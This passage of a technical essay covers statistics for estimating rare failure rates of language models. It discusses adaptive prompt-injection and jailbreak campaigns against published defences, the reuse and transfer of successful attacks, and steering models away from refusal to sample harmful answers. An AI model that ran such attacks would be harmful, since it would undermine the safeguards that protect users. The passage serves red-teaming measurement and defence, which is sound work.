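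This makes the reported precision doubtful. For agents that use tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. If a few skilled people and their favourite templates produced a large share of the successes, another 464 participants could easily have a success rate well outside that interval.

The success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how many scenarios attackers can break. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. If those attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each had succeeded independently with probability 0.5%, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. Participants broke 13 (35%), compared with all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Uneven effort explains some of the shortfall on Opus 4.5, and differences between scenarios probably explain much of the rest.

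### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects of adaptation, from attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with a fixed list of attacks or an automated attack not designed for the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They used automated methods that revised each attempt based on earlier results, as well as a competition with more than 500 human participants.

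Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded on every combination, although the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on only 75%. The group did better partly because many people made separate starts, while the search had one. The researchers expect that several independent runs would improve the search's results considerably.

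The search results don't fit a constant rate either. Against GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios within 800 queries, and the median success took 58 queries. If every query had the same chance of success in every scenario, a 75% success rate would put that median at about 270. Across all the models and defences, the median ranged from 13 to 110 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A search that gets stuck would produce this pattern, and so would a mixture of easy and hard scenarios.

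Nasr and colleagues also tracked how an attacking model's score changed as it trained against a defence. Against one defence the score stayed low and then jumped, much as in the model of one discovery. Against others it rose gradually, as in the model of steady improvement. The scores measure progress towards an attack, not the probability of success, so they support the general shape of the two models but not their numbers.

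### What a failure rate under attack refers to

Kaur argues that a harm rate always depends on the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and the sampling method, as well as on the model. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while their search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Against a defence that relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Even a comparison between a defended and an undefended system can mislead. In their human competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task, but 23.8% succeeded on the same task when a detector was screening for attacks. The detector is unlikely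 to have helped the attackers. Participants may have applied what they had learned from earlier attempts, or more skilled participants may have tried the defended version.

Rankings also depend on the test procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, but when they reran a set of successful attacks on all the models, the attacks worked more often on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods, and the one that was weaker at a single attempt was ahead by the 15th.

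Comparisons between model versions have the same weakness. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. For the newer Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in coding environments, or 2.09% with safeguards. We can't tell from these rates whether the newer model is easier to attack or the newer test is harder.

Security researchers reply that attackers choose their own procedure, so the rate that matters is the one the best procedure achieves, and this worst-case rate is a property of the system. Nasr and colleagues take this position. They want defences judged by the usual standard in computer security, against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has no artificial limit on computing power.

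Reusing attacks makes the reply stronger. Once one person has found an attack, others can copy it and start at the higher success rate, which is 0.5 in the model of one discovery. The 0.001 then describes only how long the first attacker had to search. Attackers can also search on a different system from the one under test. In the experiments by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An average over inexperienced attackers would badly understate the danger from someone who already has such a collection.

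But a tester can't estimate the worst-case rate by counting failures. The count depends on which attackers took part, so it gives at best a lower bound on the strongest attacker's success rate, whatever the value of k. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that these attackers would succeed in at most 2.3% of similar ones. A better attacker might still succeed in many more. Nasr and colleagues accept this limit, writing that an evaluation can only fail to show that a defence is broken.

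The worst-case rate is also uninformative until someone sets a budget for the attacker. If every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however small, an attacker with unlimited attempts is certain to succeed eventually. The worst-case rate over an unlimited campaign is then 100%, whether the system fails once in ten attempts or once in ten million. Limiting attempts, computing power or access to the system makes the rate informative again, but it also makes the conditions of the attack part of the rate's definition, as Kaur said they were.

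A weaker attack can be a more useful test than a stronger one. Kaur compares how likely an attack procedure is to succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these probabilities are 90% and 10%, a failed campaign lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If they are 90% and 85%, the same result lowers it only to 40%, and if they are equal, it changes nothing. An attack that breaks every system can show that none of them is secure, but its success alone can't help a developer choose between them. The number of attempts it takes is more informative for that choice.

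Still, the worst case is the right standard when a single breach would be intolerable, and a tester can sometimes establish it without counting failures. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make a model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because in most of their scenarios the attack was guaranteed to fail. That guarantee comes from the design and holds for any attacker within its assumptions, regardless of the number of attempts. The design also restricts the system to tasks it can plan in advance. Without such a guarantee, a tester can still treat each whole campaign as a single trial and measure how often a stated kind of attacker, with stated access and budget, succeeds at least once.

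## Designing and checking trials so that the guarantee holds

A whole campaign can be treated as one trial because the stop-after-k guarantee puts no conditions on what happens within a trial, so an attacker may learn from every attempt, or one mistake may lead to ten more. The guarantee requires only that each new trial has the same probability of failing, regardless of what happened in earlier trials. Testers can often arrange this, but only before the first trial. The steps, in order, are to name the target rate, define the trial, remove any remaining dependence between trials, choose k and the cap, run the test, check the results, and report them.

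### Naming the target rate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that a tester has to specify a "probabilistic threat model" before an attack success rate is meaningful. This model consists of a rule for what counts as success, a distribution from which the attacker's goals are drawn, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and resources.

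Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on the chat model Llama 2 13B. One attack succeeded on 89% of goals and the other on 31%. But the first attack could pick the most promising of 392 responses per goal, while the second had only one. The two figures therefore estimate different rates, so comparing them can't show which attack is better.

The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful requests. An attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of them, and one that wraps it in layers of fiction succeeded on 32%. When both could collect at most five responses per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. (The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not be the only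 cause.)

A usable target therefore needs quite a long definition. One example is the probability that an attacking program of a stated kind, which can send messages but can't access the model's internals, gets at least one harmful answer from a stated version of the model within 50 attempts at a goal drawn at random from a stated list.

### Making the trial large enough

The main remedy for dependence is to define a trial broadly enough that observations that depend on each other fall within the same trial. Kaur applies this to red-teaming, where an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last result, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse such calculations in their own favour by counting the prompts as separate trials. Statisticians call this mistake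 pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, describes it as pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were independent.

The right sampling unit depends on how far the dependence between trials extends. For a chat model whose errors persist through a conversation, the unit is the whole conversation. For an agent that keeps notes, it is a fixed number of tasks starting from a fresh installation. For a model that answers the same prompt many times, it is the prompt with all its answers. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) takes the last approach, treating a harmful behaviour and its eight responses as one unit when calculating confidence intervals. It also reports the rate of success on the first response and the rate of success on any of the eight.

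### A campaign test, worked through

Take the attacker who makes one discovery, with a success rate of 0.001 per attempt until the first success. Give each campaign at most m = 50 attempts, and end it at the first success. The attacker then starts afresh, with no memory of earlier campaigns. The probability that a campaign succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.0488.

The high success rate after the discovery no longer affects the count, because no campaign continues past its first success. Reaching 42 successful campaigns takes 42/0.0488, or about 861, campaigns on average. A campaign lasts 48.8 attempts on average, so the expected total is about 42,000 attempts.

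This is how many attempts the simple rule needs when trials are independent and fail once in 1,000 times. The numbers match because every attempt in the test comes from an attacker who has not yet succeeded, so each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success. Without the resets, the same attacker would reach 42 successes after about 1,080 attempts, but the estimate would depend almost entirely on when the attacker made the discovery.

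With k = 42, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 50% of 0.0488 (between 0.024 and 0.073). If the 42nd success comes in campaign 861, the exact 95% interval is 0.035 to 0.064. The guarantee now applies to the probability that this kind of attacker succeeds within 50 attempts.

The guarantee doesn't extend to longer campaigns. The attacker who improves steadily, with a success rate of t/1,000,000 on attempt t, succeeds in only 0.13% of 50-attempt campaigns. Someone who treated 1,000 attempts as 20 such campaigns would predict a 2.5% chance of success, but the true chance is 39% because the attacker keeps improving after the 50th attempt. To measure success within 1,000 attempts, the tester has to run campaigns of up to 1,000 attempts. For this attacker, reaching 42 successes would take about 107 campaigns and a total of 91,000 attempts.

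The campaign test is valid whether or not the attacking program learns, so the tester doesn't need to settle that first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares an adaptive attacker's success over ten turns with the success expected from ten independent repetitions of its first turn, and reports no gain from adapting in initial experiments.

Attackers may also differ in skill. The guarantee still holds if each campaign has a new attacker chosen at random, because the campaigns are then independent and their success rate is the average over the population of attackers. It can fail if ten attackers run 86 campaigns each. If one in ten attackers in the population is an expert and only experts succeed, a group of ten has a 35% chance of containing no expert, and such a group will never succeed, however many campaigns it runs.

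Fresh attackers are easy to supply when the attacker is a program. The tester gives it a new random seed, clears its memory and files, opens a new account, and restores the target to its starting state. People can't forget what they have learned, so each person can provide only one campaign. If each of the 464 participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues provided one campaign, a success rate of 0.0488 would produce only about 23 successes. A test with human attackers will therefore often end at its cap.

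### What the other remedies assume

Sometimes a larger unit is impractical, or people want to know the rate per trial. The table compares several ways of testing a system that has a long-run failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and whose failures come in bursts of five on average.

| What the tester waits for | Trials needed on average | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 42 failures, ignoring the bursts | 42,000 | The long-run rate, without the guarantee |
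| 378 failures (42 times the design effect of 9) | 378,000 | The long-run rate, with an approximate guarantee |
| 42 failures, scoring only every 20th trial | 840,000 | The long-run rate, with almost the full guarantee |
| 42 batches of 500 trials that contain a failure | 219,000 | The share of batches with at least one failure |
| 42 failures, restarting the system before every trial | 210,000 | The failure rate of a freshly started system |

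Restarting the system before each trial removes the dependence if the restart clears whatever caused it. But in this example, a freshly started system fails only once in 5,000 trials. That rate is right for users who also restart each time, but the system fails five times as often for users who leave it running.

When failures come in bursts, the tester can count batches with at least one failure instead of counting individual failures. This works if batches are much longer than bursts, so that few bursts run from one batch into the next. The tester can count prompts or sessions in the same way, but must assume that they are independent. To convert the result into a failure rate per trial, the tester also needs the average number of failures in a batch that has any. The test data provide an estimate of this average, but the guarantee doesn't cover that estimate.

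Scoring only widely spaced trials helps only if the dependence fades as trials get further apart. In the example, the correlation between two trials falls by a fifth with each trial that separates them, and is about 0.01 after 20. Wu and Kawai describe stopping rules that use spacing for simulated queues, where one customer's wait affects the next. The rules test whether the observations look independent and skip strongly correlated ones until they have collected enough. Spacing is sensible when skipped trials take almost no effort or when the tester can simply wait between trials. If skipped trials take as much effort as scored ones, scoring every twentieth trial wastes 19 out of 20. Spacing doesn't help once an attacker has discovered a method that works, because the attacker will still know it after a thousand more attempts.

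#### New prompts and random order

When the dependence comes from shared prompts, the best remedy is to take one answer from each of many prompts instead of many answers from a few. If the tester draws every prompt independently from the population of interest, the trials are independent and each fails with a probability equal to the population's average failure rate, however much the prompts differ. Prompts that share a source, such as a template, can still make the trials dependent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from ten. A tester who asks a language model for 10,000 different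 harmful prompts may likewise get a few dozen ideas in many wordings.

Running the trials in random order prevents an early stop from favouring whichever topics came first. *Knowing When to Stop* requires random order for its method and notes that the evaluation software it works with doesn't shuffle items by default. Shuffling relies on the system staying the same during the test. It also doesn't add prompts, so if 10,000 answers come from 100 prompts, the design effect still applies.

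#### Multiplying k by a design effect

A tester who has to reuse prompts can estimate the design effect in a pilot and multiply k by it. From a pilot on 15 school problems, each with several templates, Qiu predicted that concentrating the test on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured factor on other problems was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the problems. The prediction had to allow for the large share of the available templates that the test used. The simple formula, which ignores this, gave 2.77.

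Smaller pilots were less reliable. With six problems, the prediction ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. Because k grows with the square of the standard deviation, a prediction 38% too low would make k too small by a factor of 2.6.

Rare failures make the pilot harder. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, Qiu's pilot of 2,560 model calls would contain two or three failures, too few to estimate the correlation between them. Even with a good pilot, multiplying k corrects only the variance of the estimate, while the proofs behind the thresholds use the whole distribution. Qiu's results suggest particular caution when the score is success within several attempts. Even after being widened by the pilot's design effect, nominal 95% intervals for success within 16 attempts contained the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

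Clustered standard errors and other ways of estimating the dependence from the test itself are no safer when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for such methods. Qiu also tried a related method, which resamples whole clusters, on tests of 40 programming tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one.

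### Running the test

After defining a trial as a campaign, the tester chooses k and the cap as usual, but counts campaigns instead of attempts. If the lowest campaign success rate the test must measure well is 0.0488, a cap of 1,090 campaigns leaves less than a 5% chance, at that rate, of reaching the cap before k successes. The test then uses at most 54,500 attempts. Before starting, the tester should write down k, the cap, ε, δ, m and a rule for handling trials that crash. Dropping crashed trials can bias the result if the system crashes more often on harmful requests.

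When testers run many campaigns at once, the successful ones end early, while the unsuccessful ones use all 50 attempts. If 100 campaigns are running when the 42nd success arrives, nearly all of the other 99 would have ended without success, so leaving them out inflates the estimated success rate. Testers can avoid this by numbering the campaigns before they start, counting successes in numerical order, and ending the test only when every campaign numbered below the 42nd successful one has finished.

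Scoring errors also accumulate over a campaign. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases found successes on 100% of the requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and another language model, applying detailed criteria, on 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

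In the worked example, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would raise the measured success rate from 4.9% to 9.5%. A person should therefore confirm each flagged answer before the campaign ends, and let the campaign continue after a false alarm. That person would read about 84 answers in the whole test, half of them real successes. The tester also has to read a sample of the answers the judge passed, to estimate how many successes it misses.

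### Checking the results

The record of a finished test contains some evidence about whether the trials were independent. One check is to divide the variance of the gaps between failures, including the wait for the first, by the square of their mean. For independent trials, this squared coefficient of variation has an expected value close to 1 − p, which is near 1 when failures are rare. For bursts in the simple model, it equals the design effect, which is 9 for bursts of five.

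With 42 failures, chance alone makes this figure range from about 0.6 to 1.7. A tester who flags any value above 1.5 will wrongly flag about 5% of tests whose trials are independent. The tester will almost always detect failures that come in bursts of five. If only one failure in five leads straight to another, the design effect is 1.5, and the tester will flag the test only about a third of the time. Checking the shortest gaps between failures is a better way to find such tight clusters, because at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with 42 independent failures has only a 4% chance of containing two in a row.

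A trend test checks whether the failure rate rises or falls during the run. If the trials are independent with a constant rate, the first 41 failures are equally likely to be anywhere before the 42nd, so their average position is close to N/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.045N. An average position later than 0.574N suggests a rising rate, because it would occur by chance in only about 5% of tests. For the attacker who improves steadily, the average position is about two-thirds of N, and the test detects the improvement more than 99% of the time. If the rate doubles halfway through the run, the test detects the change only about 58% of the time. If the rate rises by half at that point, the test detects it about 30% of the time.

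The tester can also compute separate estimates for early and late trials. Suppose the 21st failure comes at trial 25,000 and the 42nd at trial 40,000. The early estimate is 21/25,000, or 0.00084, and the late one is 21/15,000, or 0.0014. The late estimate is 67% higher, but this is weak evidence of a change, because with 21 failures in each half, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 1.85 in about 5% of sound tests. With 388 failures in total, the corresponding factor is about 1.22.

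So with 42 failures, these checks reveal strong bursts and steep trends but miss moderate ones. They can't reveal a cause shared by the whole test at all. Some checks have to come from outside the count:

- To detect changes in the model, the tester can send prompts that fail about half the time at the start and end of the run. With 400 answers each time, a change of ten percentage points would show up in about four tests out of five, although a change to the model might affect the rare failures and not these prompts.
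- To find out whether the attack works at all, Kaur recommends running it against a reference model known to have the weakness. If the attack fails there too, failure against the real target means little.

A tester who runs three checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, may reject up to 15% of sound tests. Discarding those tests can raise the error probability among the rest from 5% to at most 5.9%, which is tolerable. Adjusting the estimate until it looks reasonable can't repair a failed check, so the tester should look for the cause, choose a larger trial, and run a new test.

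### What a report must contain

Published reports often leave out the information a reader would need to check the guarantee. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none reported with information about dependence between trials.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model describes a test of 328 prompts, with five answers to each, in which four prompts produced at least one answer judged worse than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per answer would better describe what users receive, but readers can't calculate it because the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

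To judge a stop-after-k guarantee, a reader needs:

- the target rate in one sentence, including the version and settings of the system, the source of the prompts or goals, and, for attacks, the attacker's access and the limit m;
- the definition of a failure, the judge's version and threshold, and how often the judge disagreed with people on answers from this system;
- what counted as one trial, what the tester reset between trials, and what all the trials shared;
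- how the tester drew and ordered the prompts, and how many separate sources they came from;
- the values of ε, δ, k and the cap, with the date on which the tester fixed them and any later departure from the plan;
- the number of failures and trials, whether the test ended at the k-th failure or at the cap, and what happened to crashed or unscored trials;
- the estimate and its interval, with the formula for each;
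- any design effect used, and the data behind it (Kaur advises calculating the exact interval from the real counts and giving a second interval that models the dependence, since a reduced "effective" number of trials doesn't belong in the exact formula);
- the results of every check, including those that raised an alarm;
- a record of every attempt in order, with its trial number and score, because, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they tried to reanalyse earlier studies, many faults can't be corrected afterwards without one.

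## Weighted sampling when failures are too rare to count

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, waiting for 42 failures takes 4.2 million trials on average, and nearly all of them pass. *Importance sampling*, a standard method in simulation, avoids most of this work. The tester draws outputs from a distribution in which failures are common, and gives each failure a small weight to correct for producing it too often. The method requires control over how the system generates its outputs and, in most versions, access to the probabilities it assigns to them.

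### How the weights work

Let P(x) be the probability that the system under test produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the tester's altered version produces it. If x is a failure, the draw scores P(x)/Q(x), which is its *weight*. Otherwise it scores zero. The average score is

Σ over failing outputs of Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ over failing outputs of P(x) = p.

Q cancels, so the weighted average equals the true failure rate in expectation for any Q that can produce every failing output that P can produce.

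Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times. It gives a harmful answer after one in ten of those openings and never after any other, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester makes half of all draws open with "Sure" and changes nothing else. Each failure then scores its weight, (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 0.0002, and every other draw scores 0. Now 5% of draws fail, and the average score is 0.05 × 0.0002, which equals the original failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

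### Stopping at a total score

Gajek and colleagues prove the guarantee for scores between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds b, dividing every score by b brings the scores into that range and raises their average to p/b. The tester therefore stops when the weighted scores add up to kb, with the same k as before, and estimates p as kb/N. This takes about kb/p draws instead of k/p. In the example, b is 0.0002, so a test with k = 42 stops at a total of 0.0084, after about 840 draws. With a less favourable sampler that has b = 0.01, a tolerance of 10% at the same failure rate takes about 752,000 draws instead of 75.2 million.

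A bound of b means the altered system is at least 1/b times as likely as the original to produce each failing output. Its failure rate is therefore at least p/b, and because that rate can't exceed 1, b can't be smaller than p. The ideal sampler would reach that limit by producing only failures, in the same proportions as the original system. Every score would then equal p, so one draw would be enough to find it. But building the sampler requires knowing which outputs fail and how likely they are, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

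The tester can also adjust the sampler during the test. If "Sure" keeps leading to failures, the tester can raise its share from half of all draws to nine in ten, and each later failure it leads to then scores 0.00011 instead of 0.0002. The scores now depend on earlier results, but the guarantee still applies because their expected value given the past is still p, as each weight uses the Q from which that output was drawn. Unlike weighted scores, pass/fail results with a constant expected value given the past must be independent.

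An attacker who discovers the same opening also makes failures more common, but the attacker's attempts come with no weights to correct for the increase. If the attacker gets the model to say "Sure" half the time, the success rate per attempt rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, and the raw count of failures rises with it. To recover the original rate, a tester would need to know how likely the attacker was to make each attempt and how likely the same attempt is in ordinary use.

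GBAS also works with weighted scores if the tester divides each score by b and uses Huber's random conversion to turn it into a failure or a pass. Every converted trial has the same conditional failure rate, p/b, so the trials are independent even if the sampler keeps learning from earlier draws. The tester can then stop after 388 converted failures, which takes 388,000 draws in the case above instead of 752,000.

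### Why the weights need a bound

Suppose the model in the example has a second way of failing that the tester doesn't know about. After openings other than "Sure", it gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, which doubles the true failure rate to 1 in 50,000. The altered system uses those openings half as often as the original, so a failure of this kind has a weight of 2. In 840 draws, the chance of seeing one is about 0.4%. In more than 99% of tests, the estimate will therefore be about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with no sign of a problem.

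An estimate from a fixed 840 draws would still be unbiased, but only because about one test in 240 would contain a failure of the second kind and give an estimate more than 100 times too high, bringing the average over all tests to the right value. Unbiasedness therefore doesn't make a single test reliable. With the correct bound, b = 2, the guarantee for k = 42 requires 4.2 million draws, twice as many as sampling from the original model.

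Large weights are hard to rule out for language models because a model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

The tester can limit the weights by using the original model for a random fraction α of draws. Q is then at least αP, so no weight exceeds 1/α. But 1/α is never below 1, and the guarantee saves draws only if b is below 1. A bound below 1 requires proof that the altered model makes every possible failure more likely, including kinds nobody has thought of. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so checking them one by one is infeasible.

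Another option is to cap the weights at a chosen value b. If the sampler is fixed, the scores then have a constant mean no higher than p, and the guarantee applies to that mean. With k = 42 and a tolerance of 50%, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least the estimate divided by 1.5. This lower bound holds even if the sampler misses a kind of failure, but the method gives no upper bound.

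Gajek and colleagues also consider scores without an upper bound. If the tester knows a number V that the variance of the scores divided by p² never exceeds, then a number of draws fixed in advance is enough after all. The tester divides the draws into batches, averages each batch, and reports the median of the averages, so that a single huge weight spoils only one batch. For V = 10, a tolerance of 50% and 95% confidence, their recipe takes seven batches of 334 draws, however low the failure rate. (Pass/fail trials have a relative variance of about 1/p, which has no upper limit, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result that no fixed number of trials works for them.)

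The tester still has to know V, and estimating it from the same draws is unsafe. In the example with two kinds of failure, a typical test gives an estimate of about 19, while the true value is about 50,000.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced the task of estimating such small probabilities for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random inputs to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable next token. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, so direct sampling would usually have found nothing.

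Two of the methods used importance sampling to favour inputs that make the target token more likely. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of these two split the activity into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and recombined them into billions of artificial samples. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but it fails when the search can't find any input that triggers the target token. None of the methods has a guarantee on relative error at a finite sample size.

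The ranking of such methods depends on how one scores their errors, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For a true rate p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a tester doesn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimating. It is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting something other than their honest estimate.

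They also test a new method based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into less rare steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the method discards the samples furthest from the target, copies the rest, and varies the copies at random. When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, this method does better than the best extrapolation method on the one- and four-layer models and ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, extrapolation does better because it tends to overestimate.

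The new method samples internal activity from a fitted distribution, and some of that activity may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu therefore say it is not a method for certifying safety. The benchmark's reference rates are also rough. At a failure rate of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four failures, so the reference has a standard error of about 48% of the rate.

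### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

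One method estimates rare failure rates with fewer samples by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. It then weights each answer by the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the process that sampled it. This weight is the product of one such ratio per token. To keep it small, the method mixes in the original model's probabilities at every token and switches back to the original model after the first few tokens. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each ratio is at most 2. The weight of a 200-token answer could still reach 2²⁰⁰, but switching back after ten tokens limits it to 1,024.

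The weighted estimates agreed with direct sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report estimating rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimates are unbiased, but without a useful bound on the weights, there is no guarantee on their relative error. Direct sampling is also a weak check at the lowest rates, because 10,000 answers contain only one failure on average when the rate is 1 in 10,000.

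#### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and shifts computation between unfinished answers. The method starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1. At set points, it sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure, and gives each group about the same number of continuations.

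Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look promising, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. The method replaces all 100 with 50 copies of promising answers, each weighing 0.0004, and 50 copies of the others, each weighing 0.0196. Within each group, it picks answers to copy in proportion to their weights, so the expected total weight of an answer's copies equals the answer's original weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. It is unbiased for any number of answers and any way of grouping them, but a failure from the unpromising group counts 49 times as much as one from the promising group.

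In one experiment, a small model continued a children's story, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. Direct sampling gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The table shows the results for 14,336 samples per run, averaged over 40 runs. The row for direct sampling and the efficiency of the two altered samplers were calculated from the binomial formula and the reported spreads.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation of one run, per 100,000 | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
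|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Steered model with weights | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.62 |
| Sampler guided by a trained predictor | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal activity, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The best version is about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but a single run still has a standard deviation larger than the rate. By the normal approximation, estimating the rate to within 50% with 95% confidence would take about 570,000 samples instead of 1.24 million. The reference rate also comes from only 13 failures in about a million samples, so the averages are too uncertain to show which method is closest to the truth.

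Failure rates on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. The reported spread of the weighted estimates was smaller than direct sampling would give in only one of three categories.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, the two altered samplers underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because they had rarely produced the stories that newly counted as failures. The best weighted ensembles estimated the new rate to within about 2%.

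The theory describes how the error of a weighted ensemble behaves as the number of answers grows without limit, but it gives no guarantee on relative error for any finite number of answers. A tester could get such a guarantee by treating each run's estimate as a single score between 0 and 1 and applying the stopping rule to independent runs. However, the only proven upper bound on a run's estimate is 1, so at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 the rule would need 4.2 million runs of thousands of samples each.

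#### Editing one answer many times

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from physics to measure how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. They cut a finished text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme texts. They repeat this millions of times, varying how strongly the rule favours such texts, and combine the results with weights. With about 400 million tokens, they reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number. Many of the extreme texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them fairly high probabilities.

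The stopping-rule guarantee doesn't apply here. Successive texts share their beginnings, and the weights contain constants that also have to be estimated from the samples, so the expected score isn't exactly p on each draw. Dorman and colleagues give 96% intervals but warn that the intervals' actual coverage needs careful interpretation. When they doubled the number of steps, some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their full size, so they claim only that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

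#### A lower bound without sampling error

A tester who accepts a lower limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate can get a finite-sample guarantee without any bound on the weights. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model supplies exact token probabilities, and multiplying them along a path gives the probability of reaching any point in the tree. Their program explores the branches that look most harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Once an answer becomes harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too, so the program can stop there and include the whole branch.

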